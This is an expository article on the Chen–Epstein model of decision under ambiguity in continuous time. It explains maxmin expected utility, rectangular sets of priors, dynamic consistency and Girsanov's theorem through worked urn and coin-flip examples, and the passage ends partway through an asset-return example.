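# Ambiguity in continuous time: the Chen–Epstein model, rectangular sets of priors and the worst-case measure

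## What problem does the model solve?

The Chen–Epstein model is a theory of choice for a decision maker who faces outcomes that unfold continuously in time and does not trust any single probability law for them. The standard case is an investor who must decide how much to save and which assets to hold without a reliable estimate of average returns. Chen and Epstein (2002), in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time*, gave the decision maker a set of probability laws instead of one, and valued each plan by its lowest expected utility over that set. This rule was older, but it was hard to use over time because a person who applies it afresh at each date may abandon a plan that looked best earlier.

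### Ellsberg's two urns

Decision theorists speak of risk when the decision maker knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and of ambiguity when the decision maker does not know which probabilities are right. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921, between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. Many theorists doubted that the distinction mattered for behaviour, because Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage had shown how to infer probabilities from a person's bets. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine shows that they think rain is more likely. On this view ambiguity reduces to risk, because a person whose choices all obey Savage's axioms behaves as though they assigned a probability to every event and then maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes.

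Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a bet on which the reduction fails. Urn I holds 100 balls, some red and some black, in a ratio entirely unknown to the subject. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A bet on red from Urn I pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn is red and nothing otherwise, and the bets on black and on Urn II work the same way. Most people are indifferent between the two colours of a single urn, but prefer Urn II to Urn I both when the bet is on red and when it is on black. A small minority prefers Urn I both times.

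Suppose the subject assigns probability p to red from Urn I, and so 1 − p to black. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the bet on red from Urn I is worth p, the bet on black from Urn I is worth 1 − p, and either bet on Urn II is worth 1/2. Someone who prefers Urn II for red must have p < 1/2. Someone who prefers Urn II for black must have 1 − p < 1/2, or p > 1/2, so no value of p fits both preferences. Risk aversion can't explain these choices, because all four bets offer the same two prizes and the curvature of the utility function therefore doesn't matter. The minority's choices lead to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

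Ellsberg gathered answers informally and reported that not everyone broke Savage's axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to them, while Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them but felt guilty about it. But a number of people, including Savage himself, wished to stand by choices that broke the axioms even after thinking the matter through. Epstein and Schneider (2010) report in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* that laboratory experiments have since confirmed the pattern many times. They add that it would be irrational for a person with poor information to behave as though it were good. Defenders of Savage's axioms reject this claim about how people ought to choose, but the finding is secure as a description of what many people do.

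Ellsberg attributed the difference between the urns to the amount, type and reliability of the information behind the odds, and to how far the evidence agrees. Subjects who have first seen a small, evenly split sample from Urn I (one red ball and one black, or two of each) are somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but they still pay much less than they would for a bet on Urn II. Ellsberg thought that the results of research and development, or the performance of a new president, were likely to be ambiguous too.

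### Maxmin expected utility

Chen and Epstein took their rule for such cases from two Israeli theorists. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, suggest that the subject has too little information about Urn I to form a single prior. A prior is a probability measure over everything that might happen. The subject therefore keeps a set of priors, 𝒫, and values an act f by

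U(f) = min over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[u(f)].

An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, u gives the utility of an outcome, and E_Q is the expectation under the prior Q. The decision maker finds the lowest expected utility of each act over the priors in 𝒫 and picks the act for which this minimum is highest, hence the name maxmin expected utility. If 𝒫 contains only one prior, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

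Epstein and Schneider illustrate the rule with a subject who lets the probability of red from the ambiguous urn range from 1/3 to 2/3. The subject values a bet on red at 1/3, using the lowest probability of red, and a bet on black also at 1/3, using the highest. Both values are below the 1/2 that a bet on Urn II is worth, so the subject prefers Urn II for either color, as is usual in Ellsberg's experiment. The worst-case prior changes with the bet, so no single pessimistic belief explains these choices. The two values add up to 2/3, whereas the values of two complementary bets under a single prior would add up to 1.

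Taking the minimum need not be paranoid, though people often read it that way. The set of priors can leave out some that are logically possible. Urn I might hold no red balls, for example, but Epstein and Schneider's subject ignores this and all other extreme possibilities. The minimum is also taken over expected utilities, not outcomes. Ellsberg pointed out that a person who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent among all the bets, since each may pay nothing. And a person can value a bet by the least favourable prior without believing that prior. In the abstract of his article, Ellsberg described people who act conservatively "without actually expecting the worst". He meant a milder rule, a weighted average of a best estimate and the minimum, but the remark also holds for maxmin.

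The meaning of the set is less settled. Gilboa and Schmeidler offered two readings: 𝒫 is either a state of belief, the natural extension of Savage's single subjective prior, or the list of distributions that a statistician regards as possible. Under the second reading, the rule becomes the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald had proposed for statistical decisions. We cannot tell from choices alone whether a large set reflects thin information or a cautious temperament. In the formal comparison that Epstein and Schneider use, one person is more averse to ambiguity than another exactly when the two have the same u and the first has the larger set.

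Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preference. They proved that a person who satisfies these axioms behaves as if maximising U for some closed, convex set of priors. Most of the axioms are familiar: preferences are complete and transitive, they have no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The theory depends mainly on two other axioms.

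Uncertainty aversion requires that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, a fair coin toss could determine whether the bet on red or the bet on black from Urn I applies. The chance of winning is then ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever the share p of red balls. The mixture removes the ambiguity, so a person who values each bet at 1/3 values the mixture at 1/2.

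Certainty independence limits how hedging can change preferences. If a person prefers f to g, they must still do so when both acts are mixed, in the same proportions, with a third act whose payoff is the same in every state. The classical independence axiom requires this for any third act, but choices in the urn example violate it. The person is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black, yet prefers a half-and-half mixture of the two to a bet on black alone, which is what black mixed with itself amounts to. Mixing with a constant act provides no hedge, so certainty independence keeps the classical requirement for those mixtures. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought this weaker axiom was easier to accept because people can picture a mixture with a constant more readily than a mixture with an arbitrary bet.

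### Information and chance over time

Nothing so far involves time. Adding it requires a few terms from the theory of stochastic processes, which are quantities that change randomly over time.

A filtration is the record of what the decision maker knows at each date, and it grows as time passes. If a coin is tossed twice, four histories are possible at the start. After the first toss, the decision maker knows whether it came up heads but not how the second will land. After the second toss, the decision maker knows the full history. F_t denotes the information available at date t.

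A conditional expectation is an average that takes this information into account. If each head in two tosses of a fair coin pays $1, the expected payment is $1 before the first toss. It rises to $1.50 after a head and falls to $0.50 after a tail.

In continuous time, randomness usually comes from Brownian motion, written W. It starts at zero and moves without jumps. Its change over any interval is independent of the past and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval. A close approximation is to toss a fair coin 10,000 times a year and move up or down by one hundredth at each toss. The position then has a standard deviation of 1/2 after three months and 1 after a year.

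Drift and volatility describe processes that W drives. Suppose that the value X of a fund follows

dX = μ dt + s dW.

The drift μ is the fund's average rate of change, and the volatility s is how strongly the fund responds to shocks. With μ = 5 and s = 20, in dollars and years, the fund gains $5 over a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20. Over one trading day, a 250th of a year, the drift adds two cents, while the shocks have a standard deviation of about $1.26. A person who watches the fund for a few weeks can therefore estimate s fairly well but μ hardly at all.

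Two probability measures are equivalent when they assign probability zero to the same events. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time give equivalent measures, because every sequence of two tosses has positive probability under both. A two-headed coin gives a measure that is not equivalent to these, because tails has probability zero. Chen and Epstein fix a reference measure P, under which W is a Brownian motion, and admit only priors equivalent to it. P need not be the true measure. The definition of utility uses it only to determine which events are impossible, and any equivalent measure could be used instead.

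### Why a minimum upsets plans

Preferences are dynamically consistent if, whenever two plans agree up to some later date and one of them is preferred at that date in every state, that plan is also preferred now. Let V_t(c) be the utility at date t of the remainder of a consumption plan c. If c′ and c coincide up to date τ, and V_τ(c′) ≥ V_τ(c) with probability one, then V_0(c′) ≥ V_0(c). The inequality at date 0 must be strict if V_τ(c′) > V_τ(c) with positive probability.

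This property matters because few people can irrevocably commit their future selves to a plan. Someone who could would choose the best plan today, and their later preferences would not matter. An investor who decides in January to sell in June if profits disappoint will be free in June to do otherwise. If the investor's ranking of the options has changed by then, the January plan was never feasible. The investor can adapt by paying for a device that forces the sale, or by settling for a second-best plan that they will be willing to carry out in June. But each January choice then depends on a forecast of how they will depart from their own plans.

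*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) gives two reasons for assuming dynamic consistency. Without it, preferences alone do not explain behaviour, and the theorist must add an account of how the earlier and later selves resolve their conflict. The second reason is specific to ambiguity. Theorists have proposed several ways to update a set of priors on new information but have not agreed on one, so it is natural to ask whether requiring consistency singles one out. Epstein and Schneider grant that this requirement may be limiting in some situations.

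With a single prior Q, consistency comes free. The law of iterated expectations states that

E_Q[X] = E_Q[ E_Q[X | F_t] ]

for any payoff X with a finite expectation: today's average is the average of tomorrow's averages. In the coin example, $1 is half of $1.50 plus half of $0.50. If a plan has the higher conditional expected utility after every history, it must have the higher expected utility now, since an average rises when everything in it rises.

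Once a minimum stands in front of the expectation, this argument breaks down, and Ellsberg's Urn I is enough to show it. Keep the interval from 1/3 to 2/3 for the probability of red, and let every prior in the set treat a coin as fair and as unrelated to the contents of the urn. Consider two plans:

- Toss the coin, then bet on red from Urn I after heads and on black from Urn I after tails.
- Toss the coin, ignore it, and bet on red from another urn that holds exactly 40 red balls out of 100.

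Before the toss, the first plan wins with probability 1/2 under every prior in the set, so it is worth 1/2. The decision maker prefers it to the second plan, which is worth 0.4. The toss gives no information about the urn, so applying Bayes' rule to each prior separately leaves the probabilities of the colours unchanged. After heads, the first plan is a bet on red from Urn I, and after tails it is a bet on black. Either bet is worth 1/3. The second plan is still worth 0.4, so the decision maker now prefers it, whichever way the coin landed.

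Ellsberg did not let his subjects choose both the colour and the urn. He noted that if they could, they might toss a coin for the colour and choose differently.

The arithmetic behind the reversal is simple. Averaging the two later values of the first plan gives ½ · ⅓ + ½ · ⅓ = ⅓, while its value at the start is ½. To reach the lower figure, the minimisation has to assume mostly black balls after heads and mostly red balls after tails, and no prior in the set makes the contents of the urn depend on the coin. In general,

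min over Q of E_Q[X] ≥ min over Q of E_Q[ min over Q′ of E_Q′[X | F_t] ],

because the right-hand side allows a fresh choice of prior after each history and the left-hand side requires one choice for good. With a single prior the two sides are equal. With several they can come apart, and then values calculated backwards from the end of the problem differ from values calculated all at once at the beginning. Chen and Epstein put the failure down to the minimisation, which destroys the additivity on which the standard recursion depends.

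### From discrete to continuous time

A recursive version of the rule already existed in discrete time. Epstein and Wang (1994), in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing Under Knightian Uncertainty*, extended Robert Lucas's 1978 model of asset prices to investors whose beliefs form a set of probability measures. They calculated utility one period at a time, taking a minimum at each step over beliefs about the next period alone. They mainly wanted to know how ambiguity affects equilibrium, and they found that under certain conditions it leaves prices indeterminate, so "animal spirits" may play a part. They gave no axioms for their utility function, which Epstein and Schneider later supplied. Chen and Epstein acknowledge that they saw the structure of the 1994 model clearly only in hindsight.

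The 2002 paper extends that model to continuous time, where theorists had until then assumed a single prior. It builds on stochastic differential utility, Darrell Duffie and Larry Epstein's framework, which separates a person's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift consumption between dates. Chen and Epstein replaced the single prior with a set of priors, which let them separate out aversion to ambiguity as well.

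Chen and Epstein also expected continuous time to make the consequences easier to see. In their model, the excess return on a security, which is what it earns on average beyond a safe asset, is the sum of a premium for risk and a premium for ambiguity. Epstein and Wang had not presented such a split, and it is not apparent in discrete time. The split mattered because shares have historically earned so much more than the safe rate that risk alone can explain the gap only if investors are implausibly averse to risk. If part of the gap compensates investors for ambiguity, a more ordinary aversion to risk is enough. To obtain this result, Chen and Epstein first had to prevent the minimum over priors from making people abandon their earlier plans, which they did by allowing only sets of priors that they called rectangular.

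## What makes a set of priors rectangular?

A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every probability law that one can build by combining its members' conditional probabilities for each next step. An event tree in discrete time is enough to explain the idea. Each node is a history up to some date, and its branches lead to the histories that may come next. For example, two coin flips make a tree with one node at the start, two after the first flip and four after the second.

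### A bet on two flips

Suppose the decision maker knows only that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet pays 1 if the two flips match and nothing otherwise, in units of utility. If the chance of heads is the same number p on both flips, they match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.5 before the first flip. The decision maker therefore prefers the bet to a sure payoff of 0.45.

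If the first flip lands heads, the bet pays only if the second does too, which has probability p. One head does not rule out any value of p, so the lowest probability is 0.4. After tails, the bet pays with probability 1 − p, and the lowest value is again 0.4. The decision maker therefore now prefers the sure 0.45, whichever way the first flip landed.

The problem remains if the second flip can have a different chance of heads from the first. If the chances are p₁ and p₂, and p₂ does not depend on how the first flip landed, the lowest probability of a match is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. That is still above 0.45, and the bet is still worth only 0.4 after the first flip.

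The chance has to vary with the history as well. Let q be the chance of heads on the first flip, q_H the chance on the second flip after heads, and q_T the chance on the second flip after tails. Each may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the other two are. The flips match with probability

q · q_H + (1 − q)(1 − q_T),

which is lowest when q_H = 0.4 and q_T = 0.6. It then equals 0.4 for every q. The bet is worth 0.4 before the first flip and 0.4 after it, so the decision maker takes the sure 0.45 at both dates.

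One of the priors that give the lower value has q = 0.5. It assigns probability 0.2 each to heads–heads and tails–tails, and 0.3 to each of the two mixed results. Each flip is fair on its own, but the two tend to differ. No coin with a fixed chance of heads behaves this way, and neither does any mixture of such coins, because two flips of any such coin match with probability at least 0.5.

Whether such a prior belongs in the set depends on what the decision maker knows about the flips. *IID* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) distinguishes identical experiments from those that are only indistinguishable. The decision maker has grounds for using a common p if they know that the same coin will be flipped in the same way, but not if they merely know equally little about each flip.

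### The definition

Let 𝒫 be a set of priors and n a node of the tree. If the history has reached n, the decision maker can update each prior in 𝒫 separately by Bayes' rule, which is called prior-by-prior updating. The updated priors form the set 𝒫(n). Each one assigns probabilities to the nodes n′ that may come next, and this distribution is called its one-step-ahead conditional. The set of these conditionals is 𝒫⁺(n).

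Epstein and Schneider call 𝒫 rectangular if, at every node n,

𝒫(n) = { Σ m(n′) Q_n′ : m in 𝒫⁺(n), and Q_n′ in 𝒫(n′) for each n′ },

where the sum runs over the nodes n′ that may follow n. To form a member of the set on the right, take the probabilities m for the next step from one prior. Then, for each place where that step may lead, take the beliefs Q_n′ about everything later from any prior in the set, including a different prior for each n′.

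The left side of this equation lies within the right for every set of priors, because any single prior combines its own next step with its own later conditionals. Rectangularity also requires the right side to lie within the left, so 𝒫 must contain the combinations that mix different priors. When the flips share a common p, 𝒫 does not contain them all. For example, one combination takes the first step from the prior with p = 0.5, the second flip after heads from the prior with p = 0.4, and the second flip after tails from the prior with p = 0.6. This is the prior above under which the flips tend to differ, and it lies outside the set.

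The name makes sense if we picture q, q_H and q_T as the coordinates of a point. The rectangular set is then a cube in which each coordinate runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the set with a common p is its diagonal, where all three coordinates are equal. Chen and Epstein similarly describe their continuous-time set as the Cartesian product of its projections.

Maxmin theory also requires the set to be convex, meaning that it contains the mixtures of its members. The cube is convex when we write its points as probabilities of the four results. In a half-and-half mixture of two of its priors, the chance of heads after a first head is a weighted average of their two values of q_H, with more weight on the prior that made the first head more likely. Both values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so their average does too. The diagonal is not convex in this sense, but adding its mixtures would leave the values of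 0.5 and 0.4 unchanged.

### One minimisation or many

Rectangularity matters because it ensures that the decision maker gets the same result by minimising once over all of 𝒫 at the start as by working backwards through the tree and minimising over the next step alone at each node.

Let X be a payoff that arrives at the end of the tree, and let V(n) be its lowest expected value over 𝒫(n). A prior that combines m with the later conditionals Q_n′ gives X an expected value of

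Σ m(n′) · E[X under Q_n′].

Hold m fixed for a moment. Because the set is rectangular, the choice of Q_n′ at one successor places no limit on the choice at another. The weights m(n′) are never negative, so the whole sum is lowest when each of these expectations is as low as it can be, which is V(n′). Only m remains to be chosen, and therefore

V(n) = min over m in 𝒫⁺(n) of Σ m(n′) V(n′).

The same argument gives V(n′) in terms of the values at the nodes after n′, and so on until we reach the payoffs. With a common p, the argument fails because p cannot be chosen separately at each node. The lowest value after heads needs p = 0.4 and the lowest value after tails needs p = 0.6, and no single prior has both.

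Working backwards also greatly reduces the computation. A tree of ten flips has 1,023 nodes at which a flip is still to come, so each prior in the corresponding rectangular set specifies 1,023 chances of heads. The decision maker can choose each one separately, by comparing the value after heads with the value after tails and giving the higher value the lowest chance the set allows.

For a plan c that provides consumption at every date, with β as the discount factor, the recursion becomes

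V_t(c) = u(c_t) + β · min over m of E_m[V_{t+1}(c)].

Dynamic consistency follows almost immediately. Suppose that c and c′ agree at date t, and that c′ is at least as good at every node that may come next. Then the expected continuation value of c′ is at least as high under every m, and so is its minimum. Suppose also that c′ is strictly better at some of those nodes and that every prior gives each node positive probability. Then c′ is strictly better than c under the m that is worst for c′. The minimum for c is no higher than its value under this m, so c′ has the strictly higher minimum. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes this property, which concerns the whole ranking of plans, from time consistency, which concerns only the best plan. A rectangular set guarantees both if every observation is possible.

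The equality between the two calculations has a counterpart outside maxmin theory. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, replace the minimum with a more general rule for turning an uncertain payoff into one number. Their condition, generalized rectangularity, requires a plan's value calculated at the start to equal its value calculated one step at a time. If both calculations use ordinary expectations, this is the law of iterated expectations.

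### From one-step beliefs to a whole set

A modeller can start building a rectangular set by specifying beliefs about the next step. Epstein and Schneider show that any set of probabilities can be used at each node, and that the set can vary with the history. In one of their examples, a large surprise widens the range of forecasts for the following period.

Choosing a set of one-step-ahead conditionals at each node determines exactly one rectangular set of priors, which consists of all priors whose conditional at every node lies in the set chosen for that node. The set is unique because rectangularity requires every combination of the chosen conditionals, and each combination determines a single prior. It can be built backward through the tree, starting one step before the end, where beliefs about the next step are beliefs about everything that remains. In practice, the set itself is often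 not needed, because the recursion for utility uses only the one-step beliefs.

The same construction turns any set of priors into a rectangular one by collecting the set's one-step-ahead conditionals at each node and allowing every combination of them. The result is the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original priors. The cube in the two-flip example is the rectangular hull of its diagonal. In both sets, the chance of heads on the next flip ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 at every node, so a bet has the same value under both unless it depends on more than one flip.

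That disagreement can be large. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, consider an urn with 100 balls that are red, blue, yellow or pink. The decision maker knows that there are as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink. If red has probability q, the four probabilities are therefore

(q, ½ − q, q, ½ − q), with q between 0 and ½.

A bet that pays 1 on blue or yellow wins with probability exactly ½ under every one of these priors. But before the colour is known, the decision maker will hear whether the ball is in the group red-or-blue or in the group yellow-or-pink. After either announcement, the chance of winning may be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth 0. The hull replaces the second q with a separate q′:

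(q, ½ − q, q′, ½ − q′), with q and q′ each between 0 and ½.

Under these priors the bet is worth 0 from the start, because q may be ½ while q′ is 0. The decision maker is now consistent, but allows for compositions of the urn that the information has ruled out.

Ceron and Vergopoulos give two axioms that, together with some technical conditions, lead a person to apply the maxmin rule to the rectangular hull of the set of priors that describes the evidence. If that set is already rectangular, the person adds nothing to it. The axioms relate the preferences that hard evidence justifies to those the person acts on. Consistency requires the person to prefer a plan now if the evidence favours it after everything they might learn at a later date. Caution requires the person to choose a plan that will no longer be ambiguous after the next announcement over one that may still be, unless the evidence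 favours the second plan after at least one possible announcement.

### Why the order of information matters

A set of priors is rectangular only relative to a particular filtration, because the definition refers to the nodes of a tree. If the decision maker learns things in a different order, a rectangular set may stop being rectangular.

The cube of the two-flip example shows this if someone reveals the results in reverse order. Consider a bet on heads at the first flip. Before any news, it is worth 0.4, the lowest value of q. Now let the decision maker see the second flip first, and suppose it is heads. By Bayes' rule, the first flip was heads with probability

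q · q_H / [q · q_H + (1 − q) · q_T].

The lowest value is 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31, at q = 0.4, q_H = 0.4 and q_T = 0.6. A similar calculation gives the same value if the second flip is tails. The decision maker therefore turns down a sure 0.35 before the news but prefers it afterwards, whichever result appears. The same set of priors prevented a reversal when the information arrived in the other order.

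Statisticians often combine a set of priors about an unknown parameter with one known law for the data. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, warns that the resulting set of joint probabilities is often called rectangular in the literature without naming a filtration. The set is rectangular if the parameter is revealed before the data. In practice, statisticians see the data first, and the set is then generally not rectangular. Lim derives from a 2018 result by Ellis that no such set can be rectangular under both orders, unless there is only one prior about the parameter or some data are impossible under some parameter values.

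A theorist must therefore decide which tree to draw. According to Hill (2013), the relevant contingencies are those that the decision maker foresees and plans for, not those that a theorist selects. On this view, it is reasonable to tie the set of priors to one tree if that tree is the decision maker's own.

### The representation theorem

So far, rectangularity looks like a convenient way to obtain consistency. Epstein and Schneider proved that a maxmin decision maker has no other way to obtain it, given a fixed tree and a few further conditions. Their plans give a lottery over consumption at each date in each state, and the decision maker has a ranking of plans at every node. They impose five axioms:

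- At each node, the ranking depends only on what the decision maker knows there, and only on what the plans provide from then on in histories that are still possible.
- At each node, the ranking satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.
- The ranking of lotteries with known odds does not depend on the node, and comparisons between lotteries on two successive dates do not change when both dates move together.
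- The rankings are dynamically consistent from each date to the next.
- At the start, the decision maker treats every event in the tree as possible.

The second axiom is a little stronger than a direct translation of Gilboa and Schmeidler's. It requires that mixing two plans with the same third plan, whose lotteries can vary by date but not by state, does not change which of the two is preferred. Such a third plan cannot hedge against ambiguity.

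With a finite horizon and finitely many possible histories, the five axioms hold if and only if there are a discount factor β > 0, a utility index u that is not constant, and a closed, convex and rectangular set 𝒫, such that the ranking at each date t follows

V_t(c) = min over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ Σ β^(s−t) u(c_s) | F_t ],

where the sum runs over the dates s from t onwards. Every prior in 𝒫 gives positive probability to every event in the tree. The axioms determine β and 𝒫 uniquely. They determine u up to the choice of its zero and its unit. A complete record of the person's preferences would thus reveal exactly one set of priors. The theorem does not force β below 1, but a further axiom about impatience does.

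The conditional expectations in the formula apply Bayes' rule to each prior, so prior-by-prior updating follows from the theorem. Epstein and Schneider compare this with ordinary expected utility, where a person who maximises expected utility at every node is dynamically consistent exactly when they update their single prior by Bayes' rule. If consumption occurs only at the end, a maxmin decision maker is dynamically consistent exactly when the set of priors is rectangular and they update every prior in it by Bayes' rule.

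Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised another updating rule, maximum likelihood, in 1993. The decision maker keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability. If both flips have the same p, only p = 0.6 would survive a first head and only p = 0.4 a first tail. The value of a bet that the flips match would then rise from 0.5 to 0.6 after either result, so the decision maker would prefer a sure 0.55 to the bet before the first flip and the bet to a sure 0.55 after it. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) explicitly gives up dynamic consistency in return for a rule that works for any set of priors and any order of information. It also describes a proposal by Hanany and Klibanoff that keeps a form of dynamic consistency by letting updated preferences depend on past choices and on which options were available, a dependence that Epstein and Schneider's first axiom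 excludes.

The proof first applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem at each node separately to obtain a set of priors. The third axiom ensures that u and β are the same at all nodes, but nothing yet connects the set of priors at one node with the sets at the next.

Under dynamic consistency, two plans that agree today and have equal utilities at every node that may come next must have equal utilities now. Today's utility therefore depends on the future only through next period's utilities V_{t+1}, and it rises when they rise. Epstein and Schneider show that this dependence has the properties that characterise a minimum of expectations, so today's utility is u(c_t) plus β times the lowest expected value of V_{t+1} over some set of one-step probabilities. Because the set of priors in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is unique, this one-step set must be the one that the priors at the node imply.

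Each V_{t+1} is a minimum over the priors at a later node. Substituting those minima gives a single minimum over all combinations of one-step probabilities with later conditionals. This set of combinations represents the same preferences as the original set of priors at the node. Both sets are closed and convex, so they are equal by uniqueness of the representation. This equality is the definition of rectangularity. Induction through the tree then shows that the set at each node consists of the Bayesian updates of the initial priors. *Recursive maxmin preferences and rectangular priors* (Amarante and Siniscalchi, 2019) later gave a simpler, five-page proof.

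Part of the result is older. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, found that maxmin preferences could be dynamically consistent while the decision maker applied the same kind of rule at every stage and ignored histories that were no longer possible. Two other families of preferences could do this only if they departed from expected utility in at most one stage. Epstein and Schneider credit Sarin and Wakker with observing, in a special setting, that a rectangular set implies dynamic consistency. They also credit Wakai with independently reaching a similar characterisation while studying when people with maxmin preferences have no reason to trade with one another.

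The theorem does not show that everyone should want to satisfy its axioms. Epstein and Schneider describe a three-colour urn for which dynamic consistency conflicts with a natural choice. They find dynamic consistency more convincing when people form their beliefs one step at a time, as in typical models of macroeconomics and finance.

### The ambiguous random walk

The simplest such model is a random walk with uncertain odds. A process W starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 at each date. The decision maker knows only that the chance of a move up lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, where ε is a number from 0 to 1. Epstein and Schneider use the same interval at every node, which generates a unique rectangular set. If ε = 0, the set contains only the ordinary random walk.

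The interval is constant, but the chances under a particular prior can vary. The two-flip example is the first two steps of this walk with ε = 0.2, and a bet on matching flips is a bet that W ends up two units from where it began. The worst priors for this bet make W more likely to turn back after its first move. For a bet that pays more the higher W ends up, the worst prior has the lowest chance of a move up at every node.

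Each step has a mean between −ε and ε and a variance between 1 − ε² and 1, so both are ambiguous. This changes as the steps become smaller and more frequent.

In a coin-toss approximation to Brownian motion with 10,000 steps a year, each step moves W up or down by 0.01. An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for the chance of an upward step would be very wide here, because a chance of 0.6 at every step would raise W by 20 over the year on average, against a standard deviation of about 1. This average rise would grow without limit as the steps became shorter, so the interval must narrow to keep the ambiguity at a sensible size.

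As the steps get shorter, the range of probabilities must narrow in proportion to √Δ to keep the range of expected change per year fixed. Let each step last Δ years and have size √Δ, and let the chance of a move up lie between (1 − κ√Δ)/2 and (1 + κ√Δ)/2. The expected change in a step then lies between −κΔ and κΔ, so the expected rate of change lies between −κ and κ per year, however short the steps are. With κ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps a year, the chance of a move up ranges only from 0.4975 to 0.5025, but the expected change over the year ranges from −0.5 to 0.5.

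The variance of a step lies between Δ(1 − κ²Δ) and Δ. In the example, the annual variance rate is between 0.999975 and 1. This gap vanishes as Δ goes to zero, so in the limit the decision maker is sure of the volatility and uncertain only about the drift, which may take any value between −κ and κ at each moment and after each history.

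## How does Girsanov's theorem turn doubt about probabilities into doubt about drift?

The random walk with uncertain odds becomes a Brownian motion with uncertain drift as its steps shrink. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about changing from one probability measure to another, leads to the same conclusion directly in continuous time. Chen and Epstein used it to build their set of priors.

### From odds to drift

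Suppose the chance of a move up is always at its upper limit, (1 + κ√Δ)/2. The steps are then independent, and W_t has mean κt. As Δ goes to zero, its variance tends to t and, by the central limit theorem, its distribution becomes normal. Donsker's theorem extends this from a single date to the whole path, so the limit is a Brownian motion plus a drift of κ per year. If the chance is always at its lower limit, the drift is −κ. Epstein and Ji (2013), in *Ambiguous Volatility and Asset Pricing in Continuous Time*, call this walk the building block of the Chen–Epstein model.

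We can also compare the probabilities that two priors give to a whole path. Let P make every step a fair toss, and let Q give each move up a chance of (1 − θ√Δ)/2. Write δW for the change in W over one step, which is √Δ or −√Δ. A move up is 1 − θ√Δ times as likely under Q as under P, and a move down is 1 + θ√Δ times as likely. Both factors equal 1 − θδW. If z is the ratio of the two probabilities for the path so far, each step therefore changes it by

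δz = −zθ δW.

With 10,000 steps a year and θ = 0.5, the chance of an up move under Q is 0.4975. A path that ends the year where it began has 5,000 up moves and 5,000 down moves, so its ratio is 0.995⁵⁰⁰⁰ × 1.005⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.88. For a path that ends at −1, the ratio is about 1.46, because down moves are more likely under Q.

The ratio has a simple limit. For small x, the logarithm of 1 − x is close to −x − x²/2, and (δW)² is exactly Δ at every step. Adding up the logarithms over t years gives −θW_t − ½θ²t, so in the limit

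z_t = exp(−θW_t − ½θ²t).

At θ = 0.5, t = 1 and W_1 = 0 this is e^(−0.125), which is again about 0.88.

### The change of measure

In continuous time, θ may vary with the date and the history, and it has as many components as W. Chen and Epstein call it a density generator. It determines a process z through

dz_t = −z_t θ_t · dW_t, with z_0 = 1,

where the dot means that we multiply matching components and add the results. The solution is

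z_t = exp( −½ ∫₀ᵗ |θ_s|² ds − ∫₀ᵗ θ_s · dW_s ),

where |θ_s|² is the sum of the squared components. The new prior Q has density z_T with respect to P, written dQ/dP = z_T. This means that Q(A) = E[1_A z_T] for any event A, where 1_A equals 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise, and E is the expectation under P. In other words, Q reweights each history by its value of z_T.

The probabilities under Q add up to 1 only if z_T has an expected value of 1. This holds if z is a martingale, a process whose expected future value always equals its present value. In the random walk it is automatic, since δW has mean zero. In continuous time it can fail if θ becomes very large. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, who write the same formula with U = −θ, point out that the exponential is in general only a local martingale, and the expected value of such a process can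 fall below 1. Novikov's condition is enough to rule this out:

E[ exp( ½ ∫₀ᵀ |θ_s|² ds ) ] < ∞.

If |θ| never exceeds some number k, this expectation is at most exp(½k²T), so the condition holds. Because z_T is always positive, P and Q assign probability zero to the same events.

Girsanov's theorem then states that

W_t^Q = W_t + ∫₀ᵗ θ_s ds

is a Brownian motion under Q. Rearranged, dW_t = −θ_t dt + dW_t^Q, so under Q the original process W has drift −θ and the same volatility as before.

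For a constant θ and a single date, we can check this by completing the square. Under P, the density of W_t at w is proportional to exp(−w²/2t). Multiplying by z_t gives

exp(−w²/2t − θw − ½θ²t) = exp(−(w + θt)²/2t),

which is the shape of a normal distribution with mean −θt and variance t. The reweighting has moved the mean and left the variance alone.

Consider an asset whose return has a drift of 6% a year and a volatility of 16% under P, so that dR = 0.06 dt + 0.16 dW. Under the prior with θ = 0.2,

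dR = 0.06 dt + 0.16(−0.2 dt + dW^Q) = 0.028 dt + 0.16 dW^Q.

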